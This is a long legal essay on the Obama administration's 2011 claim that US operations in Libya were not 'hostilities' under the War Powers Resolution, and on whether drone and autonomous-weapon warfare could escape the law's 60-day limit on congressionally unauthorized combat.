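# The 2011 Libya "Hostilities" Interpretation and Congress's Control over Remote and Autonomous War

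## What the War Powers Resolution requires and what the United States did in Libya

The War Powers Resolution, a 1973 United States law, limits how long a president may keep American forces in combat abroad without congressional approval. Its central rule, the 60-day clock, applies when forces enter "hostilities", a word the law does not define. In 2011 the United States joined an air campaign in Libya that continued past the 60th day without authorization from Congress. President Barack Obama's administration kept the operation going and argued that American activity in Libya, which by then included strikes by remotely piloted drones, did not amount to hostilities. It did not claim that the law was unconstitutional.

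Harold Koh, the State Department's Legal Adviser, defended the administration's position that US operations in Libya were not "hostilities" under the War Powers Resolution of 1973. In *Libya and War Powers*, his testimony to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on 28 June 2011, he argued that the mission, the exposure of US troops, the risk of escalation and the military means were all limited. Senators immediately objected that the same reasoning would let a president fight with missiles and drones without congressional approval. Legal scholars later raised the same concern about autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. How justified the concern is depends first on the resolution's wording and on what American forces did in Libya.

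### Why Congress passed the law

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war and to raise and fund the armed forces, and it makes the president their commander. Most lawyers agree that a president may repel an attack on the country without waiting for Congress, but whether he may send forces into fighting abroad on his own authority has long been disputed. The dispute grew sharper after the Korean War, according to *The War Powers Resolution*, a history of the law by the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of Congress. The Vietnam War then led Congress to legislate. In 1964 Congress had passed the Tonkin Gulf Resolution, a broadly worded statement of support for "all necessary measures" in Southeast Asia, which presidents then cited as authority for the whole war. The Congressional Research Service's *War Powers Resolution* (2025), a guide to the law's procedures,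 says the 1973 drafters were particularly concerned about the deployments to Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia over the following decade.

Richard Nixon vetoed the bill. He argued that Congress could not order troops home by a resolution that never came to the president for signature, and that a deadline triggered by congressional inaction was an unconstitutional check on his powers. Congress overrode the veto on 7 November 1973. The Congressional Research Service reports that every president since has regarded the law as an infringement on the Commander in Chief's authority. Obama's lawyers did not use that argument for Libya. Koh told the senators that Congress has powers "to regulate and terminate uses of force". The administration therefore had to justify its actions under the statute's own terms, and its case depended largely on the meaning of "hostilities", which the statute does not define.

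### The report, the clock and the order to withdraw

The text of the *War Powers Resolution* (1973) is short, and three of its provisions do most of the work.

Section 4(a) requires the president to report to Congress in writing within 48 hours when, without a declaration of war, forces enter hostilities or circumstances that clearly indicate imminent involvement in them (section 4(a)(1)). The same requirement applies when forces enter foreign territory, airspace or waters equipped for combat, or substantially enlarge a combat-equipped force already abroad. The report must give the circumstances, the legal authority for the action and its estimated scope and duration.

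Only a report required under section 4(a)(1) triggers the deadline in section 5(b). The president must end the use of force within 60 calendar days of the date he submitted that report or the date it was due, whichever is earlier. The deadline does not apply if Congress declares war, passes a specific authorization, extends the period by law, or cannot physically meet because of an armed attack on the United States. The president can add up to 30 days, but only to withdraw the troops, and only by certifying in writing that their safety requires the extra time.

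The phrase about when a report was due is meant to stop a president from evading the limit by not reporting, but someone still has to decide that section 4(a)(1) applied. The Congressional Research Service counted 168 reports submitted by presidents between 1975 and March 2017. Only one cited section 4(a)(1), Gerald Ford's 1975 report on the recapture of the merchant ship *Mayaguez*, which he sent after the action was over. Congress can make the determination itself, as it did in 1983 when it declared by law that section 4(a)(1) had become operative for the Marines in Lebanon on 29 August of that year. Courts have been reluctant to make it. In 1982, Judge Joyce Hens Green dismissed a suit by members of Congress over US military advisers in El Salvador and left the fact-finding about hostilities to the political branches. The executive therefore usually interprets "hostilities" first, and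 its interpretation stands unless Congress has the votes to contradict it.

Section 8 bars anyone from inferring authority for hostilities from a spending bill or a treaty unless legislation specifically grants that authority and refers to the Resolution. A United Nations Security Council mandate, which rests on a treaty, therefore does not stop the 60-day clock. Section 8 also provides that the Resolution gives the president no power he would otherwise lack, so the 60 days are not permission to fight. Executive branch lawyers nevertheless infer from the Resolution that presidents may sometimes begin hostilities without Congress's approval, because otherwise it would make no sense to require a report after hostilities begin and an end to them two months later.

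Section 5(c) was meant to let Congress act sooner. It requires the president to remove forces engaged in hostilities abroad without authorization whenever Congress directs him to by concurrent resolution. Such a resolution needs a simple majority in each chamber and does not go to the president, so he cannot veto it.

The Supreme Court undermined this mechanism on 23 June 1983 in *INS v. Chadha*, which concerned an immigration statute that allowed one chamber of Congress to overturn an executive decision. The Court held that an act with that kind of legal effect must follow the Constitution's procedure for making law, which requires passage by both chambers and presentment to the president. Two weeks later it affirmed a ruling against a veto that required the agreement of both chambers, as section 5(c) does. No court has ever ruled on section 5(c), and some scholars think *Chadha* may not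 reach it, but according to Anderson (2026), in *What Congressional Resolutions Mean for the War in Iran*, the conventional view is that the provision is probably unconstitutional. The House Manual's *Statutory Legislative Procedures* says only that the section "should be read in light of" the case. Most analysts believe the 60-day clock would survive, because section 9 of the Resolution keeps the remaining provisions in force if one is held invalid.

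Later in 1983, Congress added a substitute by creating a fast track in the Senate for joint resolutions that order a withdrawal. A joint resolution has the force of law, but the president can veto it, as Donald Trump did with one on Yemen in 2019. Congress then needs a two-thirds vote in each chamber to end a war against the president's wishes. On 23 June 2026, both chambers passed a concurrent resolution under section 5(c) for the first time, directing Trump to end hostilities with Iran. A White House official replied that it had no force of law (Zengerle, 2026, *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war, rebuking Trump*). *Chadha* thus made the 60-day clock more important to Congress than its drafters had planned, because the clock is the only part of the scheme that binds a president without a vote, provided that the situation counts as hostilities.

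### War, armed conflict and hostilities

Three legal terms for fighting run close together in this debate, and an operation can meet one and not another.

The constitutional term "war" governs whether a president needs Congress's approval before starting a military operation. The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), the Justice Department office whose opinions normally bind the executive branch, applied its test for the term to Libya in *Authority to Use Military Force in Libya* (1 April 2011). The opinion recorded advice that OLC had given before the first strikes. OLC first asked whether the operation served important national interests, and found two: stability in the region and the credibility of the Security Council. It then asked whether the operation's "anticipated nature, scope, and duration" would make it a war. Generally only "prolonged and substantial military engagements" meet that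 threshold, typically ones that expose American personnel to significant risk over a substantial period. OLC had earlier placed below it a planned deployment of up to 20,000 troops to Haiti in 1994 and another of about 20,000 to Bosnia in 1995. It also pointed to some two months of bombing in Yugoslavia in 1999, which President Clinton began without specific authorization. The Libya operation looked smaller, with plans for airstrikes and support missions but no ground troops except perhaps for search and rescue, no territory to conquer and no bombardment to prepare for an invasion.

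This test judges an operation by what is expected at its start, and it could not settle what would happen on the 61st day. OLC used the 60-day clock to support its reading. It reasoned that by tolerating hostilities for 60 or 90 days, Congress had shown that it cared most about major, prolonged conflicts such as Korea and Vietnam. That argument depends on the premise that an operation can be "hostilities" without amounting to "war".

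"Armed conflict" is a term of international law. Its existence determines whether the laws of war apply, including the rules on whom soldiers may target and how they must treat prisoners. International lawyers also use the term "hostilities", for instance when they ask whether a civilian has taken a direct part in them. Koh (2011) stated in *Questions for the Record*, his written answers to senators, that the executive had not generally used this law-of-war concept to interpret the War Powers Resolution. On that view, the United States could be a party to an armed conflict abroad, and bound by the laws of war, without being in "hostilities" under the Resolution.

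Two accounts, written two years apart, disagree about what "hostilities" means in the Resolution. The older is in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *War powers resolution of 1973*, the report that accompanied the House bill on 15 June 1973. The committee explained that the drafters had replaced "armed conflict" with "hostilities" because they considered the new word "somewhat broader in scope". It covered fighting that had begun, and also "a state of confrontation in which no shots have been fired" if there was a clear and present danger of armed conflict. "Imminent hostilities" covered an earlier stage, when there was a clear potential for either fighting or such a confrontation.

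The executive branch defined "hostilities" in 1975, after the evacuations from Indochina and the *Mayaguez* affair, when Congress invited the administration to explain how it understood the term. Monroe Leigh, Koh's predecessor at the State Department, and Martin Hoffmann, general counsel of the Defense Department, replied in a letter of 5 June 1975 to Clement Zablocki, chairman of the House subcommittee on international security and scientific affairs. They wrote that hostilities meant a situation in which US units were "actively engaged in exchanges of fire with opposing units of hostile forces", and that the word could be defined meaningfully only when applied to an actual set of facts. Koh, who quotes the letter, also reads it as suggesting that the term need not cover limited missions or sporadic attacks on American forces stationed abroad.

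A naval standoff in which neither side has fired could count as hostilities under the House committee's definition but not under Leigh and Hoffmann's, although it might still qualify under the statute's separate phrase, "imminent hostilities." Neither definition is law. The committee spoke for only one chamber, but it was explaining the bill before the vote. Leigh and Hoffmann wrote their 1975 letter after enactment, on behalf of the branch that the law was supposed to restrain, and the letter is influential because later administrations used it repeatedly. Congress has never chosen between the two definitions by statute. The disagreement was still unresolved in May 2026, when Tess Bridgeman, a former deputy legal adviser to the National Security Council, measured the Iran war against both at a seminar described in Brookings' *The Iran War and the War Powers Resolution* (2026).

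### Libya, February to June 2011

Protests against Muammar Qadhafi, who had ruled Libya since 1969, began in mid-February 2011, and his forces answered with shelling and air attacks. On 26 February the Security Council imposed an arms embargo and an asset freeze, without authorizing force. On 1 March the US Senate urged the Council to take further action to protect civilians, including a possible no-fly zone. By 17 March Qadhafi's army was close to retaking the rebel city of Benghazi, and he promised on the radio to show "no mercy and no pity". Later that day the Council adopted Resolution 1973 by ten votes to none, with five abstentions. It allowed member states to take "all necessary measures" to protect civilians and to enforce a no-fly zone, and it ruled out a foreign occupation force.

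Obama met congressional leaders on 18 March and publicly demanded a ceasefire. American strikes on air defences and military airfields began at about 3 p.m. Washington time on 19 March. He informed Congress two days later, within the 48-hour limit, in the White House's *Letter from the President regarding the commencement of operations in Libya* (2011). He wrote that the strikes would be limited in "nature, duration, and scope" and would prepare the way for other members of the coalition. He cited his own constitutional powers as legal authority. He described the letter as "consistent with the War Powers Resolution" and, like nearly all his predecessors, did not mention section 4(a)(1).

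The United States then handed the lead to NATO. OLC dated the transfer of responsibility to 31 March, while Obama and Koh both used 4 April. The White House's *Letter from the President on the War Powers Resolution* (2011), a periodic report that Obama sent on 15 June, lists what US forces continued to do after the handover. They supplied intelligence, logistics and search and rescue, and US aircraft helped to suppress and destroy Libyan air defences. From 23 April, armed Predator drones carried out precision strikes on "a limited set of clearly defined targets". The United States had deployed no ground troops except to rescue the crew of a US aircraft on 21 March.

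Congress had not authorized the operation by 20 May, the 60th day after Obama's first letter, but the drone strikes and support missions continued. In June, according to JURIST's *Obama releases report justifying actions and cost in Libya* (2011), the House passed a resolution critical of the operation, and Speaker John Boehner wrote to warn Obama that he had five days left. Even with the full 30-day extension for a withdrawal, the limit would have fallen on 19 June.

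The Obama administration (2011) answered on 15 June by sending Boehner a 32-page report, *United States Activities in Libya*, with a classified annex. The report put the cost of military operations and humanitarian aid at about $800 million as of 3 June. It also gave the administration's first detailed public explanation of why the campaign could continue without Congress's approval, according to the News Tribune's *White House defends legality of Libya mission*. The White House now argued that the operations were "distinct from the kind of 'hostilities'" covered by the 60-day provision. The Washington Times (2011) quoted the factual grounds: no sustained fighting, no active exchanges of fire with hostile forces, no ground troops, and no American casualties or serious threat of them. On the same day, a bipartisan group of House members sued to stop the operation.

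## Koh's case that Libya was not "hostilities", and the case against it

Koh testified before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on 28 June 2011, nine days after even the extended time limit would have run out. Until then, the administration had explained its legal position in only a few sentences of its 15 June report. Koh did not dispute that Congress could set the limit. Senator Richard Lugar, the committee's senior Republican, asked in writing whether the executive still agreed with a 1980 OLC opinion that a 60-day limit was constitutional, and Koh replied that it did.

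Koh argued that Congress had deliberately left "hostilities" undefined and that the practice of presidents and Congress had since given the word meaning. Under that practice, he said, four limits on the Libya operation together kept it outside the 60-day clock. Louis Fisher, a war powers scholar at the Constitution Project, rejected the argument at the same hearing. Peter Spiro, a law professor at Temple University who also testified, thought the operation lawful but found Koh's reading of the statute only "plausible".

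### An undefined word

Koh argued that Congress had left the word "hostilities" open on purpose. He cited Senator Jacob Javits, one of the War Powers Resolution's main sponsors, who was asked about the word's vagueness at a House hearing in 1973. Javits conceded that it was vague and said "that decision would be for the President to make". Koh concluded that Congress had not wanted a rule that would automatically cut off military operations regardless of the circumstances.

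The 1973 House report is hard to reconcile with this account, because the committee described "hostilities" as somewhat broader than "armed conflict". When Lugar asked whether US forces were engaged in an armed conflict in Libya, Koh answered that, for purposes of international law, they were. If every armed conflict also counts as hostilities, his answer implies that US forces were in hostilities. Koh replied that the House report had not defined either term and that the two tests were distinct. In his view, the War Powers Resolution calls for examining the facts of an operation, particularly the dangers US forces face.

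In *Koh's Written Testimony on the WPR*, University of Texas law professor Chesney (2011) was "underwhelmed" by the first part of this reply. A large body of law explores what "armed conflict" means, so the committee's comparison had meaning. Chesney added that one could always argue that the House report should not control the outcome. That would have been a stronger reply, since a committee report is not law, but it would have weakened Koh's own evidence, because a sponsor's answer at a hearing is not law either.

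### The practice of presidents and Congress

Koh drew the meaning of "hostilities" from the 1975 definition, which requires active exchanges of fire with hostile units, and from later statements that built on it. In 1980 the Justice Department reaffirmed the 1975 analysis and wrote that the Resolution was primarily concerned with "full military engagements". In 1993 the State Department told Congress that "intermittent military engagements" did not require withdrawal under the 60-day rule.

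Koh then listed operations in which Americans had fought and died while the executive denied that the clock applied. In Lebanon in 1983, about 1,600 Marines ashore came under repeated attack, and four died. In Grenada the same year, 1,900 troops landed and nearly 20 died. Ground combat in Somalia killed more than two dozen US soldiers in the summer and autumn of 1993. In the Persian Gulf in 1987 and 1988, American forces protecting oil tankers fought Iranian forces several times. If none of these operations counted as hostilities, an air campaign with no American casualties could hardly count either.

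The listed precedents are weaker than they appear. In 1983, Congress passed a law that contradicted the executive's position on Lebanon. Grenada did not test the 60-day limit because Reagan withdrew the combat troops before it expired, as Druck (2012) points out in *Droning On*. The closest comparison is the 1999 air war over Kosovo, which continued past the 60th day. According to Spiro, the Clinton administration's lawyers argued that Congress had satisfied the Resolution by funding the operation. Spiro considered that argument questionable, and Obama could not use it because Congress had appropriated no money specifically for Libya.

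Much of what remains consists of the executive's own statements about the limits of a law meant to restrain it. Koh answered that Congress had taken part in the practice too, and he quoted its leaders on Libya. House Speaker John Boehner had said on 1 June that the administration had legally met the law's requirements, and Senate Majority Leader Harry Reid said on 17 June that the law had "no application" to Libya. But Boehner warned Obama about the deadline within two weeks of his remark. Spiro, although he supported the operation, gave much more weight to a formal pronouncement by Congress than to isolated statements by its members.

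### The four limits

Under Koh's four-factor reading, an operation is not the kind of "hostilities" that the 60-day clock covers if its mission, the exposure of US troops, the risk of escalation and the military means used are all limited.

Koh described the mission as a supporting role in a NATO operation to protect civilians under a Security Council mandate, and he used the mandate as evidence that the mission was narrow. Fisher objected that neither the Security Council nor NATO can authorize an American war in place of Congress, but Koh did not claim that they could. Lugar disputed that the mission was narrow, saying that the campaign had grown from protecting civilians into an "all but declared" effort to drive Qadhafi from power.

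A more technical objection came from section 8(c) of the Resolution, under which the "introduction" of US forces includes assigning American personnel to command, coordinate or accompany foreign forces engaged in hostilities. British and French aircraft were bombing Libya under a NATO chain of command headed by an American officer. Section 8(c) therefore seemed to bring the United States into hostilities even if American aircraft never fired. Koh replied that the wording of section 8(c) matches a different clause, which requires the president to report to Congress but does not start the clock. Otherwise, he argued, a president would need legislation to keep a single military adviser with a foreign army. Chesney had thought the objection "rather damaging" but found this reply "pretty effective".

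Critics attacked the second limit, exposure, the most. Koh told the senators that US forces had suffered no casualties, faced no significant threat of them and were not exchanging fire with the enemy. He noted that the clock applies when a president introduces forces "into hostilities", whereas section 5(c), on withdrawal by concurrent resolution, refers to forces "engaged in hostilities". Koh thought the first phrase showed that Congress was mainly worried about sending Americans into danger. Amar (2011) made a similar argument in *Bomb Away, Mr. President*, published in Slate. He wrote that American planes and drones were dropping bombs without taking fire, so US forces were arguably "above" hostilities rather than "into" them. He also noted that the section containing the clock refers to the safety of US forces. That reference is weak evidence, because it belongs to the rule on the 30-day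 extension, which matters only once the clock has run.

The Defense Department itself had treated the area as dangerous. In April it began paying an extra $225 a month in "imminent danger pay" to service members who flew over Libya or served on ships within 110 nautical miles of its coast. Koh answered that troops in Burundi, Greece, Haiti and dozens of other countries received similar pay, and that nobody seriously believed the United States was in hostilities there. His reply shows that such pay does not prove hostilities in the legal sense, but the payments still weaken a claim that the risk was negligible.

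Fisher's strongest evidence was the Nixon administration's bombing of Cambodia. He testified that anger at the bombing helped build support for the War Powers Resolution. The campaign involved no ground troops, no sustained exchanges of fire and no substantial American casualties, yet Congress understood it as hostilities. Congress is therefore unlikely to have meant the resolution to exempt air wars just because the pilots are safe.

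The bombing of Cambodia is a serious objection to the simpler troop-risk reading, under which force is not "hostilities" if it does not put US service members in harm's way. It is a weaker objection to the four-factor reading, because the bombing was massive and would have failed the test of limited means. Fisher was answering the report of 15 June, and the passage he quoted from it put no limit on how much force the United States could use. Koh added that limit in his testimony. He also acknowledged that the Congress of 1973 had just lived through "secret bombing campaigns", and he contrasted them with an operation in Libya that was open, brief and internationally approved.

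On escalation, Koh pointed to the absence of ground troops and compared Libya with the 1991 Gulf War, when the United States had over 400,000 troops in the region. In his written answers he added that no other country in the region opposed the operation. Senator Jim Webb, a Democrat, disagreed. Government Executive's *Senators, administration clash over Libya operations* (2011) reports that he saw a potential for escalation and said two-thirds of the troops supporting the campaign were American. When Lugar asked what specific limits applied to the operation's duration, Koh replied that it remained limited in duration and listed his four factors, but gave no date. Under Koh's reading, an operation that stayed small enough could continue indefinitely, because the 60-day clock measures only time and none of the four factors does.

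Koh gave figures for the fourth limit, military means. Allies were flying 75% of all sorties and 90% of strike sorties, and since the handover to NATO the United States had dropped less than 1% of the munitions it used in Kosovo. He put the Kosovo total at more than 23,000 weapons in his prepared statement, so 1% would be about 230. The American contribution was mostly intelligence and refuelling. According to press reports in June, the United States had also carried out about 60 strikes on Libyan air defences and about 30 Predator drone strikes over the same period. These counts are compatible with Koh's figures, but he was comparing Libya with a major air war, while his critics were asking whether some 90 strikes in less than three months amounted to hostilities in any ordinary sense.

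The figures also leave out the opening phase, when the United States led the campaign and attacked with Tomahawk missiles and warplanes. The statute has no rule for an operation that begins as hostilities and then shrinks. Koh's case works only if the clock stops, or no longer matters, once the American role becomes small enough.

Lugar also pressed Koh on the support missions, asking whether the United States would regard people who provided the Taliban with refuelling, intelligence and electronic warfare as taking part in hostilities. Koh treated this as a question about the laws of war, which have their own concept of hostilities. Lugar also suspected that the administration was refusing to call drone strikes hostilities to protect its campaign against al Qaeda. Koh answered that Congress had already authorized that campaign in 2001, drones included, so calling the Libya strikes hostilities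 would not have restricted it.

Koh said the legal conclusion might have been different if any of the four factors had been absent or present to a different degree. He called their combination in Libya an "unusual confluence" and did not claim that any one factor was enough by itself. But he gave no threshold for any factor and no method for weighing them against each other, so the executive would judge in each new case whether the combination was close enough to Libya's.

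Spiro doubted that the dispute over the word mattered much. He told senators not to read the War Powers Resolution "in the way one would address the tax code", and said that past practice could support either side. He thought that no responsible president would end an operation he considered important simply because Congress had failed to act, and that if the argument about hostilities were unavailable, the president's lawyers would find another. He advised Congress to use its control of funding instead. He expected this to become easier as wars relied less on ground troops, because members could cut off funds with less fear of stranding soldiers. Fisher, by contrast, argued that the Constitution gives Congress the decision to go to war, except to repel sudden attacks and protect American lives overseas.

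### The dispute inside the administration

Obama's lawyers had disagreed for weeks about whether the Libya operation amounted to hostilities. *Executive Branch Crisis Lawyering* (Goldsmith 2018) reports that White House Counsel Bob Bauer told Obama on about 10 May, ten days before the 60th day, that he had a "looming" legal problem. Caroline Krass, the acting head of OLC, and Jeh Johnson, the general counsel of the Defense Department, advised that American activities in Libya were hostilities and that the law required Obama to end them or scale them back. Bauer and Koh believed that the operation could continue as it was, and Obama accepted their view. The New York Times revealed the split on 17 June, and Goldsmith drew attention to it that night in *President Obama Rejected DOJ and DOD Advice, and Sided with Harold Koh* (2011). Fox News reported that the lawyers disagreed partly over whether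 firing missiles from drones amounted to hostilities.

A president may reject OLC's advice, but presidents rarely do. Critics objected to the procedure as much as to the result. OLC usually gathers the views of other departments before issuing its own opinion. This time the White House asked Krass informally for OLC's view, along with the views of other lawyers, and Obama chose among them. Morrison (2011), in *Libya, “Hostilities,” the Office of Legal Counsel*, examined this process separately from the merits of the theory. OLC can restrain a president largely because he cannot easily get a different answer elsewhere, so much of that restraint disappears if the White House collects several opinions and picks one.

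Bauer (2018) later challenged the standard behind this criticism, that OLC and other senior lawyers should give the president what they believe is the best view of the law. He argued that lawyers do not work this way in a national security crisis, and that the standard wrongly narrows the legal options they can offer. By his approach, Koh's reading would only need to be reasonable, and Spiro's testimony supports at least that much. But reasonableness is a modest defense of a reading that let the president continue a bombing campaign against the advice of OLC, which normally settles such questions.

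OLC's opinion of 1 April made the position harder to defend. Fisher noted that it had described the operation as a "use of force" that involved destroying Libyan military assets, and he doubted that OLC could then have credibly denied that there were hostilities. The opinion had also relied on the 60-day clock to justify starting the campaign, but when the time came to end it, the administration argued that the clock did not apply.

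### What Congress and the courts did

The House voted on Libya four times in June but neither authorized the operation nor stopped it. On 3 June it adopted Boehner's resolution, by 268 votes to 145, which criticized Obama for acting without authorization and demanded the information that he supplied on 15 June. Also on 3 June, the House rejected, by 148 to 265, a concurrent resolution from Representative Dennis Kucinich that would have ordered a withdrawal under section 5(c). On 24 June it refused to authorize the operation, by 123 to 295, and then refused to cut off money for American strikes, by 180 to 238.

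Spiro called the House's actions contradictory and took them as proof that inaction by Congress does not always mean disapproval. But the drafters of the 60-day clock had planned for this situation. If the Libya operation counted as hostilities, the failure of the authorization on 24 June left it unlawful whatever happened to the funding bill.

The Senate came closer to formally rejecting Koh's reading. John Kerry, the committee's Democratic chairman, and the Republican John McCain had introduced S.J. Res. 20, which would have authorized the mission for one year and prohibited ground troops (Associated Press, 2011). Koh asked the senators to approve it, and the committee did so 14 to 5 on the afternoon of his testimony, after adding a finding that the operations were hostilities under the War Powers Resolution. Kerry accepted the amendment, although he had said a week earlier that American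 involvement did not reach that level, according to Opinio Juris' *Too Bad Administration’s WPR “Hostilities” Gambit Isn’t Working (It Might Have)*. The article, which was sympathetic to Koh, predicted that whatever Congress passed would include such a finding and would probably prevent later presidents from using his argument.

In early July, Reid cancelled a procedural vote on S.J. Res. 20 after Republicans insisted that the Senate spend its time on the federal debt limit. The full Senate never voted on the resolution, so neither chamber formally adopted the committee's finding.

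On 20 October 2011, the day Libyan rebels captured and killed Qadhafi, a federal district court in Washington dismissed *Kucinich v. Obama*, the lawsuit that Kucinich and other House members had filed in June. The judge ruled that the members lacked standing, meaning that they had not shown the kind of personal injury that allows someone to sue, and did not decide whether the operation was hostilities. Marquette Law School noted soon afterwards that federal courts had consistently dismissed suits under the Resolution without ruling on the merits. Congress had still not authorized the operation when NATO ended it on 31 October, more than seven months after the first American strikes.

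## The argument that remote and autonomous war could escape the 60-day limit

The senators who questioned Koh on 28 June 2011 raised concerns that went beyond Libya. Lugar warned that the administration's reasoning would let a president wage war with missiles and drones without asking Congress. Government Executive reported that Bob Corker, a Tennessee Republican, objected that by Koh's logic even a nuclear attack on Libya might not count as hostilities. Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, asked whether the 1973 War Powers Resolution needed updating for newer ways of fighting.

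Koh replied that drones got no "free pass" and that carpet bombing by Predators would be a different case from Libya. He also conceded that a law about introducing "Armed Forces" into hostilities might not cover unmanned weapons. These answers are hard to reconcile. A large enough drone campaign would start the 60-day clock if the amount of force matters, but the campaign's size would be irrelevant if the clock starts only when people enter the fighting.

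Several legal scholars later developed the senators' worry. Put together, their argument has four premises:

1. The 60-day clock depends on danger to American troops.
2. Unmanned weapons remove that danger.
3. A machine may not count as "Armed Forces" that a president introduces into hostilities.
4. When fewer Americans die, Congress and the public have less reason to resist a war.

The arguments about danger to troops and the meaning of "Armed Forces" are separate legal grounds for avoiding the 60-day limit, so rebutting one does not rebut the other. The claim about casualties is a political one about whether Congress would step in if the law failed.

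### How far the clock depends on danger to troops

Laura Dickinson, a law professor, argues in *Drones, Automated Weapons, and Private Military Contractors* (2018) that unmanned weapons and hired contractors have let presidents' lawyers call a use of force too minor to need Congress's approval, because few American soldiers are likely to die. Chen (2012), in *Restoring Constitutional Balance*, had already described the Obama administration's position as being that there were no hostilities as long as American military casualties were minimal or nonexistent.

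That describes the troop-risk reading, which the executive branch adopted in 2025, better than it describes what Koh told the Senate. Exposure of US troops was only one of his four factors. A nuclear bomb would fail the test of limited means and almost certainly the test of limited escalation, so Koh had an answer to Corker that a lawyer relying on troop risk alone would not have.

Koh's answer still doesn't settle how to treat campaigns larger than the 30 or so drone strikes in Libya but smaller than carpet bombing, which would mean thousands of bombs. Because Koh gave no number, government lawyers could classify a campaign of 300 drone strikes as "hostilities" or not.

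The 1975 definition supports the scholars' premise more strongly than Koh's testimony does, because it requires an exchange of fire, which a strike launched from beyond the target's reach does not involve. Taken literally, the definition exempts a bombardment of any size if the people being bombed cannot shoot back. The House committee's 1973 explanation weighs against the premise because it does not require that Americans be the ones in danger.

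### Who remains in danger

In *Drone warfare and the erosion of traditional limits on war powers* (2017), Geoffrey Corn, a law professor and former Army officer, argues that drones differ from earlier weapons mainly in how many advantages they combine. Cruise missiles are precise, and a sniper can watch a target before firing. A drone can watch a target for long periods and strike it precisely while its operator stays safe, so the worst case, Corn writes, is the loss of the aircraft.

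Corn's point about safety is strongest for his main example, the campaign against al Qaeda and similar groups. These groups rarely have a weapon that can bring down a drone, let alone one that can reach its pilot. But a government with ballistic missiles can attack the airfield where the drone refuels, even if it can't find the pilot.

Drones also need many people. According to Dickinson, a 24-hour combat patrol by Predators or Reapers can require up to 350, and a surveillance mission by the larger Global Hawk can require 300 to 500. Many of these people can work far from the fighting, but others fuel and arm the aircraft at bases overseas. The Libya operation also used crewed aircraft and ships.

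An enemy can retaliate elsewhere too, for example against an embassy, a merchant ship or a base in a third country. Under the four-factor reading, that possibility counts as a risk of escalation before anyone is hurt. Under the troop-risk reading, it matters only if service members are in danger, so an attack on civilians would not count. Even attacks on troops may not be enough for the executive branch, because Koh read the 1975 letter as excluding sporadic attacks on forces stationed abroad.

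Some of the people in danger are not service members. At the height of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, the US government employed more than 260,000 contractors, who at times outnumbered its troops there. Dickinson argues that using contractors lowers the official casualty count, which makes an operation look smaller both legally and politically. The use of CIA officers raises a similar problem. Chen cites press reports from March 2011 that CIA officers were on the ground in Libya, gathering intelligence for airstrikes, while the administration stressed the absence of ground troops. Unmanned weapons make their operators safer, but a test that counts only service members will overstate the safety of the whole operation.

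### Whether a machine counts as "Armed Forces"

Eric Talbot Jensen, a law professor at Brigham Young University, gives the fullest version of the point Koh conceded. Jensen (2014) argues in *Future War and the War Powers Resolution* that Congress wrote the law for people fighting one another on a limited battlefield. Newer weapons separate the person who starts an attack from its effects in both time and space. A military can program a drone in advance so that nobody is near it or steering it when it fires. Jensen predicts that presidents will decide that neither "armed forces" nor "hostilities" applies to such weapons and will send Congress no report.

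Section 8(c) of the statute offers some support for this view, because its example of "introduction" involves people: American personnel who accompany or command foreign troops. But the section says that the term "includes" this case, which leaves room for others. "Armed Forces" also ordinarily refers to organizations such as the Navy and the Air Force, which have always fought with machines. An Air Force squadron that flies Predators belongs to the Armed Forces wherever its pilots sit. Obama's report to Congress of 15 June 2011 fits this understanding, since it listed the Predator strikes alongside the other activities of US forces in Libya.

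The argument is weak for weapons that service members launch and supervise. It is more plausible for a weapon that someone put in place months earlier, or for computer code, because it is less clear what force the president has introduced and where.

Accepting the argument would exempt armed drones from this law's reporting requirements as well as its 60-day limit. A president who denies only that there are hostilities must still report within 48 hours when combat-equipped forces enter foreign airspace, with some exceptions. But every reporting duty in section 4(a) applies only when Armed Forces are introduced. If an armed drone is not part of the Armed Forces, the president can send it abroad without reporting to Congress under this law. Koh did not use that argument to defend the Libya operation.

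Jensen proposes an amendment that would extend the War Powers Resolution to the "supplies or capabilities" of the armed forces and to violations of another country's sovereignty. The amendment would clearly cover drones and computer attacks, but it would also cover many acts that few people call war, such as an unarmed surveillance flight over a country that has not agreed to it. Chen would replace the Resolution with a broader law requiring the president and Congress to consult before the United States goes to war.

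### What autonomy adds to distance

Most armed drones are remote weapons, not autonomous ones, because a person controls them from elsewhere. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof complained that the debate lacked a coherent definition of autonomous weapons. *The Killer Robots Are Here* (Crootof, 2015) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can select and engage targets independently, using the information it gathers and the limits programmed into it. In a second article, *War, Responsibility, and Killer Robots* (Crootof, 2015), she asked how such systems might affect the constitutional power to go to war. She began from the legal scholar John Hart Ely's charge that Congress had already surrendered its role in that decision, well before the Defense Department made such weapons a priority.

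Autonomy does little to make the attacker safer, because remote weapons already keep the attacker far from the target. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), a chapter from a US Defense Department institute, places artificial intelligence after long-range artillery, strategic bombing and precision missiles in a series of technologies that separate those who use force from those who suffer it. A cruise missile crew in 1999 was about as safe from its target as the supervisor of an autonomous drone would be.

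Autonomy could let a president use more force from that distance. Dickinson reports that demand for drone missions during the campaign against the Islamic State led to a shortage of pilots. Aircraft that choose and attack targets without a pilot would ease that shortage, although they would still need fuel, bombs and mechanics. A president could then run a larger or longer campaign with the same number of people. A larger campaign is harder to exempt from the 60-day limit under the four-factor reading, because its means are less limited, but its size makes no difference under the troop-risk reading.

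Speed is a separate concern. Practice Source's *Using Artificial Intelligence in Warfare Creates Constitutional Concerns, Argues Professor* summarizes a paper by Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, on wars that unfold too quickly for people to make every decision, so that governments might rely on machines to repel attacks or carry them out. Deeks urges Congress to legislate for strong oversight of AI in decisions to resort to force. The War Powers Resolution assumes that a president decides to send forces into a fight and can explain the decision within two days, which would be harder to defend as an assumption in such a war.

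That assumption would still hold in most foreseeable campaigns. Someone has to choose the enemy, deploy the weapons and switch them on, and the president remains answerable for that order. Congress also still controls funding, but this may be less useful against a short campaign fought with weapons the military has already bought. Obama paid for the Libya operation without a specific appropriation.

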